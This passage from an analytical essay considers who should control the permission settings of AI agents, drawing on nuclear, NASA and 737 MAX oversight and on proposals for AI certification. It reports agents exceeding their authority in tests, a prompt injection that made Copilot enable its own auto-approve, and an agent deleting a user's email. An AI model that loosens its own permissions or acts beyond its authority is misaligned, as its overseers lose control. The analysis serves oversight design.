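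The planted errors would have to be rare and varied, or programmers would learn to recognize the tests rather than real dangers. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a firm might use the results in performance reviews. Programmers who feared that could protect themselves by interrupting everything, so the firm should also count how much harmless work they stop.

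## Who should hold authority over the setting

The less closely people watch an agent after loosening its settings, the more it matters who can loosen them. At present the operator usually decides, within any limits the developer has built into the product. An operator could instead give the decision to an internal office with no stake in output, and lawmakers could give part of the authority to a certifier or a regulator. The best evidence on such arrangements comes from safety engineering, particularly from nuclear plants, the space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX. The arrangements for AI agents are newer, and some are only proposals.

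### What each candidate knows and gains

| Who decides | What they know | What they gain from loosening | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The task in hand | Less waiting, fewer prompts | Settings for their own session |
| Operator | Its own data, backups and past mistakes | Faster and cheaper work | Settings for all its staff |
| Developer | Test results and failures across many customers | More use of its product | Any limit it builds into the product |
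| Independent office inside the operator | The operator's records, if it has access | Little, if its budget doesn't depend on output | Refusals, if senior managers back them |
| Outside certifier | The results of its own tests | Fees from firms that want a certificate | Withdrawal of the certificate |
| Regulator | Reports from many firms, often late | Political credit for growth | Fines and orders to stop |

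The people who know most about a particular job often have the most to gain from a looser setting. An operator knows how much damage its agent could do, but it also benefits from faster work. Its staff may be more tempted than the operator itself, because a programmer who turns off approval prompts saves time while the operator bears most of the harm. In the earlier model of an operator choosing alone, someone who bears 25% of the harm picks a looseness of 0.5, and someone who bears 5% picks 0.83.

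A developer can learn of a one-in-10,000 accident long before most operators do, because it hears from thousands of them. But it can't tell which of its customers have good backups, and it earns more when they use the agent more. A certifier funded by fees may lose business to a more lenient one. A regulator can stop an activity, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, but it often acts only after something has gone wrong.

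### Why the agent should not change its own setting

An agent with an explicit penalty may have no reason to tamper with it. In the three-plan example, an agent with λ at 1 values the careful plan at 4 and the fast plan at 2. If it cut λ to 0.5, it would then follow the fast plan, which it currently values less, so it would leave λ alone.

Most deployed agents have no such penalty in their objective. Developers train them to finish tasks, and the permission settings, which sit outside the model, sometimes block the quickest way to do so. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authority in about a fifth of test runs where doing so was tempting. An agent that could edit its own permissions could also take the shortcut of loosening them.

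If an agent can change its own conservatism setting, anyone who manages to give it instructions could change the setting too. In 2025, Johann Rehberger showed that hidden text could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, edit its own settings file to turn on auto-approve, which let it run commands on the programmer's computer without asking. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but any agent that can write to the file holding its permissions has the same weakness.

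A check also loses its value when the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a way to measure this. Let b be the chance that an agent makes a harmful mistake in a given situation, and t the chance that a reviewer then misses it. Averaged over all situations, the share of mistakes that get through is

average b × average t + Cov(b, t)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the situations that fool the agent also tend to fool the reviewer. Suppose the agent makes a harmful request once in 100 cases, and the reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests in general. If their mistakes are unrelated, a harmful request gets through in one case in 1,000. If the reviewer instead misses 80% of the harmful requests that this agent makes, one gets through in every 125 cases, which is eight times as many. An agent that approves its own request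 to loosen a setting is the extreme case, because it has already judged the request acceptable.

Ghanem concludes that people should always make certain decisions themselves, including whether to change the range of actions an agent may take, disable a control or replace a model. The evidence that AI models share mistakes is still partial. Researchers have measured shared mistakes between pairs of programs that AI models wrote and between models that judge each other, but Ghanem treats the wider claim, that models share mistakes when they build, defend and test the same software, as a hypothesis.

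None of this is a reason to stop an agent from tightening its own setting or asking a person to loosen it. Overman and Bayati's automatic rule is also compatible with this argument, because a formula the agent does not control moves λ toward a target that a person has chosen.

### Limits written into a nuclear licence

The owner of a nuclear plant has its own standing reason to loosen safety margins, since running closer to the limits can mean more electricity to sell. But in the United States, the owner cannot set those limits alone. It proposes them based on its safety analysis, and they become part of its licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) under section 50.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*.

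A safety limit protects the barriers that hold in radioactive material by bounding a quantity such as pressure. In an example from NRC teaching material, a safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and the licence then sets the limit at that value.

The owner must also set an automatic protective device, such as a reactor trip, to act early enough that the plant never reaches the limit. If pressure can rise another 100 pounds while the equipment responds, and the gauge may read 25 pounds too low, the trip must come at a reading of 1,200 or below. Other parts of the licence list the equipment that must be working while the reactor runs, and the tests that show it is.

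If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the owner must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, and record the cause and what it has done to prevent a repeat. The owner may not restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it. The owner therefore has to justify restarting, whereas before *Challenger* engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe in order to stop it.

Asking permission for every change would be unworkable, because plants change their equipment and procedures all the time. Section 50.59, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, sorts the changes that need approval from those that don't. The owner must ask first if a change would alter the technical specifications, or if it meets any of eight criteria. Four of these concern more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or an equipment malfunction. The others cover

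- a new type of accident
- a malfunction with a new kind of result
- a change to a design limit for one of the barriers
- a departure from the approved method of calculating safety.

Without the last criterion, an owner could make a change look safe by switching to a more favourable calculation, much as an operator could justify a looser agent by redefining what counts as an accident.

The owner must keep a written explanation of why each change it made without asking did not need approval, and must send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Small increases in risk can still add up, because each new change is compared with the plant as earlier changes have left it. Ten changes that each raise the frequency of an accident by 5% together raise it by 63%. The fixed safety limits and the regular reports are partly meant to catch this.

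The owner also applies the test itself, which caused a dispute at the San Onofre plant in California. Southern California Edison installed new steam generators in 2010 and 2011 after concluding that it needed the NRC's approval only for some related changes to its technical specifications. NRC inspectors reviewed its evaluation and did not object. In January 2012, one of the generators leaked. The radiation dose was tiny, but more than 100 tubes had worn badly after one year, and the company permanently closed the plant in 2013.

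The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had missed an opportunity to notice the design changes. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, a former NRC official told the inspector general that the company should have asked for approval and that the NRC would have refused the design. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) replied on behalf of the NRC staff, in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, that the rule was sound. They said it only determines who has to approve a change, and blamed a design error that nobody had recognised.

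Both may be right. A full review might have found the error, but an owner applying a test can't flag a danger they don't know about. The operator of an AI agent would have the same difficulty. Before Summer Yue's agent deleted her email, she would have had no reason to report a bigger inbox as a new kind of risk.

Regulators can also loosen safety rules. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules, which its chairman said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The agency cited decades of operating experience, as well as a new law and a presidential order. Under Barkett and colleagues' test, which distinguishes rule changes that respond to safety information from those that respond to outside pressure, the operating experience counts as learning and the law and order count as political pressure.

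### What NASA did after *Columbia*

The shuttle program had to meet a launch schedule, but it could also waive its own technical standards. After the 2003 accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA in its *Recommendations* to separate the two. An independent engineering authority would own the technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers. It would be funded directly by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported.

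The board also wanted this authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. That power matters as much as control over waivers, because before both shuttle accidents staff had come to classify recurring damage as acceptable. One of the investigators says in a Department of Energy transcript that they had seen a similar balance of power work well in the Navy's submarine safety program.

NASA responded by giving authority to individual experts, known as technical warrant holders, for each major system and engineering discipline. They had separate funding and did not report to program managers. A warrant holder had equal standing with a program manager on questions of human safety, and headquarters settled disagreements. An outside task group judged that this arrangement met the intent of the board's recommendations, according to SpaceRef.

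In 2006, soon after setting up this arrangement, NASA began to move the authority from the warrant holders into its existing engineering departments under a new administrator, Michael Griffin. Program managers still could not change the technical requirements for safe operation. Before a flight, the engineers certified that the requirements were good enough, the program manager certified that the shuttle met them, and safety staff certified that the manager had complied. But the engineers who set the requirements now worked in the same departments that did technical work for the programs.

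Griffin (2013), in *The Role of Governance*, defends having two chains of command that meet only at the top. With a single chain, he argues, either schedule or technical perfection would always win. In his example, program managers wanted to launch a shuttle flight in 2006, but engineering and safety officials appealed because foam might break off the fuel tank. Nobody could settle the dispute at a lower level, so it came to Griffin, who allowed the launch, and the crew returned safely.

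A safe return doesn't show that the decision was right, since shuttles had also returned safely with eroded O-rings for years before *Challenger* was lost. The procedure was still better than the earlier one, because the person at the top heard the objection and had to answer for overruling it. Its weakness was that Griffin was also responsible for meeting NASA's commitments to the space station and for retiring the shuttle by 2010. An office inside an organisation is independent only up to the level where one person is responsible for both safety and output.

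That independence also has to be maintained. In its report for 2025, NASA's safety advisory panel said that technical authority depends on consistent standards, enough resources, lasting support from leaders, and freedom from cost and schedule pressure. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that the panel worried staff losses and uncertain budgets were putting NASA's oversight at risk. The panel also found that fixed-price contracts had reduced the agency's ability to oversee the companies that build its newer spacecraft.

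### How Boeing came to certify its own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an outside authority with full legal power over the 737 MAX, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Under this scheme, a unit of Boeing employees represents the agency inside the company and performs certification tasks on its behalf. This gives the agency access to expertise it lacks and lets its own inspectors concentrate on the most important questions.

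The fatal flaw was in software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. As Barkett and colleagues recount, Boeing first intended it for rare situations when the nose pointed steeply upward. During development the company gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Faulty sensor data then set off the software on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died.

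The arrangement failed in more than one place. Congressional investigators found that some of Boeing's authorised representatives had not passed on information that could have made the aircraft safer. In a case Business Jet Traveler describes, a representative raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and the design did not change enough. When the FAA's own engineers objected to parts of the process, their managers overruled them. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) quotes the investigators' finding of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

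Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of successful cooperation had replaced independent checking. This is the drift view applied to the overseer. A regulator that delegates a little and sees no accident has reason to delegate more, just as a programmer who sees no accident has reason to approve more commands automatically.

The FAA's later handling of Boeing is more encouraging. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the Boeing 787. From September 2025 it let Boeing issue some certificates again, in alternating weeks, Airways reports, which let the FAA compare Boeing's results with its own on similar aircraft. After eight months of review it found them comparable, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, and in July 2026 it restored the full delegation.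 Boeing's wider authorisation runs for three years at a time, the FAA notes, so it lapses unless renewed.

A certificate for one aircraft confirms that the factory built it properly, which is simpler to judge than whether the design is safe. The FAA (2026) says that it performed or directly reviewed significant work in safety-critical areas of the design of a newer model, the MAX-7.

### Ceilings and certificates for AI agents

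The two leading American developers use layers of permission. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the firm that deploys the model, then the user's. Text that an agent finds in a web page or a file has no authority by default, so it cannot legitimately loosen the agent's conservatism settings.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it within what the operator allows. An operator can extend its users' permissions, but not beyond its own. Under the constitution, Claude should also look harder at requests to unlock riskier behaviour than at requests to be more careful.

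In practice these limits are loose, and they leave the prevention of ordinary damage, such as a deleted database, mostly to the operator. Both documents also rely largely on training, which shapes the model's behavior imperfectly, whereas a sandbox blocks a forbidden action even if the model attempts it.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose an externally checked "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which a particular agent may run. They define the levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs every step to an observer who can only switch the agent off. To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the certified level and no higher. A third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, would then run its own private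 tests.

In one proposed test, the agent first attempts its tasks alone. If it falls short of a set success rate, a person gives approvals, then advice, then more help until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

The certificate covers one set of tools and one working environment. If the developer adds a tool that can alter a database, the certificate lapses and the developer has to reapply, though a minor update could get a quicker review. This would address one weakness of a clean record, which is that people keep trusting it after the agent has changed.

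Adjustable settings are harder to certify. If an operator can switch an agent from asking about everything to asking about nothing, the certificate has to cover the loosest mode available or lapse when the operator changes modes. The certificate also measures how much the agent involves people, not how much damage it can do. According to the proposal itself, an agent that needs one careless approval can be about as risky as one that needs none.

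### What the law asks of operators and developers

The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". Its main duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. A deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a risk must suspend use and tell the provider.

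Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. This resembles the nuclear industry's test for changes. A deployer that moves a setting within the range the provider assessed should remain a deployer, but one that switches off human oversight the assessment relied on may become a provider. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems, so the rule would not apply to a programmer who turns off approval prompts on a laptop.

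The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, the most detailed recent proposal from a company is in Dario Amodei's November essay. It would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures concern how developers train and use their own models, so they would affect an operator's settings only indirectly, for example if outside testers found a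 model unsafe to run without approvals.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had earlier dared the companies to slow down by themselves, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it is supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, since rivals can gain from a shared limit, and a large company can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a new competitor. But a government that can block a company's training run has more power over that company than it does under the current voluntary policies. The charge would be stronger if the companies chose and paid the evaluators, or wrote the thresholds. The 737 MAX suggests a related danger, that evaluators who spend years inside a company come to see its problems as the company does.

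### A request to delete records for good

A hypothetical case can show how much it matters who decides. A retailer's agent cleans up its live customer database, preparing 20 batches of deletions a day, and an engineer spends five minutes checking each batch. In 600 batches, no customer has lost a record by mistake. The retailer now wants the agent to delete records permanently without approval. A wrong deletion would create 2,000 hours of work for the firm, not counting the harm to its customers.

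If the operator controls the setting, the manager of the clean-up project decides, perhaps the same afternoon, after seeing 600 batches without an accident. Removing the approval step saves 100 minutes a day. However, the engineer had refused three of those batches because they contained records the retailer still needed, so without approval it can expect a wrong deletion about once in 200 batches, or every ten working days. The permission to delete without approval has no end date, so it will probably last until the first accident. Switching it off then takes a few seconds but doesn't restore the deleted records.

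Suppose instead that the developer has set a ceiling, so that its agent cannot permanently delete records unless a person confirms. The developer decided this before the retailer asked, using its own tests and reports of accidents at other firms, and it knows nothing about the 600 batches. The ceiling stays until the developer changes the product, and it can change it for every customer at once. The ceiling prevents the loss here, as long as the engineer reads the confirmation requests. It also restricts firms with excellent backups, and a frustrated engineer could bypass it by giving the agent a script that deletes the records. Neither Codex nor Claude Code seems to have such a ceiling, since both offer a mode with almost no checks.

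An independent office in the retailer would ask for the refusals as well as the accidents. It would find that 12 of the 600 batches contained records that customers were disputing, and that the agent tried to delete them in three. Engineers would then give the agent a list of open disputes, and the office would test it on a copy of the database with 300 planted cases of this kind. If the agent made no mistakes, its failure rate in such cases would probably be below 1%, by the rule of three. Such cases occur in one batch in 50, so wrong deletions would probably occur in fewer than one in 5,000 batches.

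That is still not good enough for permanent deletion. At 2,000 hours per accident, the expected loss could be as high as 24 minutes a batch, to save five minutes. The office therefore refuses the request as it stands and offers an alternative in which the agent moves deleted records to a holding area for 30 days before they are permanently deleted. If the firm notices 95% of wrong deletions in that time and repairs each in two hours, the expected loss falls to at most 73 seconds a batch. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Nuclear law similarly requires the NRC, under section 50.92 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Issuance of amendment*), to be "particularly sensitive" to requests with irreversible consequences.

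The office grants the permission for 90 days and limits it to one table of the database and a maximum batch size. A wrong deletion turns approval back on automatically, and only the office can turn it off again, as with a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit. The permission also lapses if the developer replaces the model. After 90 days the retailer has to apply for renewal, with about 1,300 more batches as evidence. Even if all of them are clean, they support a bound of only about one in 430, so the office would still rely mainly on planted cases.

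This outcome depends on the office having access to the log, the skill to design the test and the authority to refuse. A small firm may have none of these, but it could still copy the parts that need the fewest resources, which are the holding area, the end date and a second person who has to agree.

### Objections to outside authority

Checking an AI system can take less knowledge than building one. An outsider doesn't need to know how a model works to plant 300 dangerous cases and count the failures. Another simple method is to adapt the FAA's alternating weeks. An operator's automatic reviewer could handle most requests while an outside reviewer took a random share, and a growing difference between the two would be a warning. Many engineers would still say that outsiders don't understand the system well enough to judge it, and Barkett and colleagues accept much of this. Building the most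 advanced AI systems produces the expertise to evaluate them, so the gap between developers and everyone else grows each year. The FAA delegated work to Boeing for a similar reason. Barkett and colleagues add that outside evaluators need funding from someone other than the firms they evaluate, and access that does not depend on those firms' cooperation.

Slow approval delays work, and people evade it, as users of coding agents do when prompts pile up. Ghanem proposes approving a range of actions in advance instead of each action. The agent works at full speed inside that range, and people audit a sample afterwards and record who allowed each widening of the range. The nuclear rules similarly let owners make most changes without waiting, and Boston Medical Center's two-nurse rule for alarm limits also avoided a wait. The delay may also be small compared with the benefit. If the retailer's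 review takes 40 hours of staff time, the 100 minutes a day saved on approvals make up for it in 24 working days.

A developer's ceiling gives a few companies power over what everyone else can do with their agents. A developer could forbid a use because it competes with its own product, or change a limit overnight for thousands of firms that had planned around it. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that customers, including governments, may reject a developer's view of what they should be allowed to do. These concerns are a good argument for keeping ceilings narrow. An operator that risks only its own files needs no ceiling, while one that holds other people's medical records has a weaker claim to decide alone. Developers could also publish their limits, give notice of changes and hear appeals. For limits that protect the public, a legislature has a better claim to decide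 than a company, although the NRC's proposal and the EU's postponement show that public authorities also feel pressure to loosen limits.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. An operator can retrain such a model or remove the software around it, so developers cannot enforce a ceiling and certification is voluntary in practice. However, carelessness is more common than a determined effort to remove safeguards, and most people keep the defaults they are given. Some controls also operate outside the model. For example, a database can be set to block permanent deletions from any account that an agent uses, whoever built the agent. Liability for damage and duties on deployers, like those in the AI Act, apply whichever model a firm runs. These measures can influence a hospital or a bank with assets and a reputation to lose, but neither they nor any other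 arrangement that relies on permission will do much about someone who runs a modified model anonymously.
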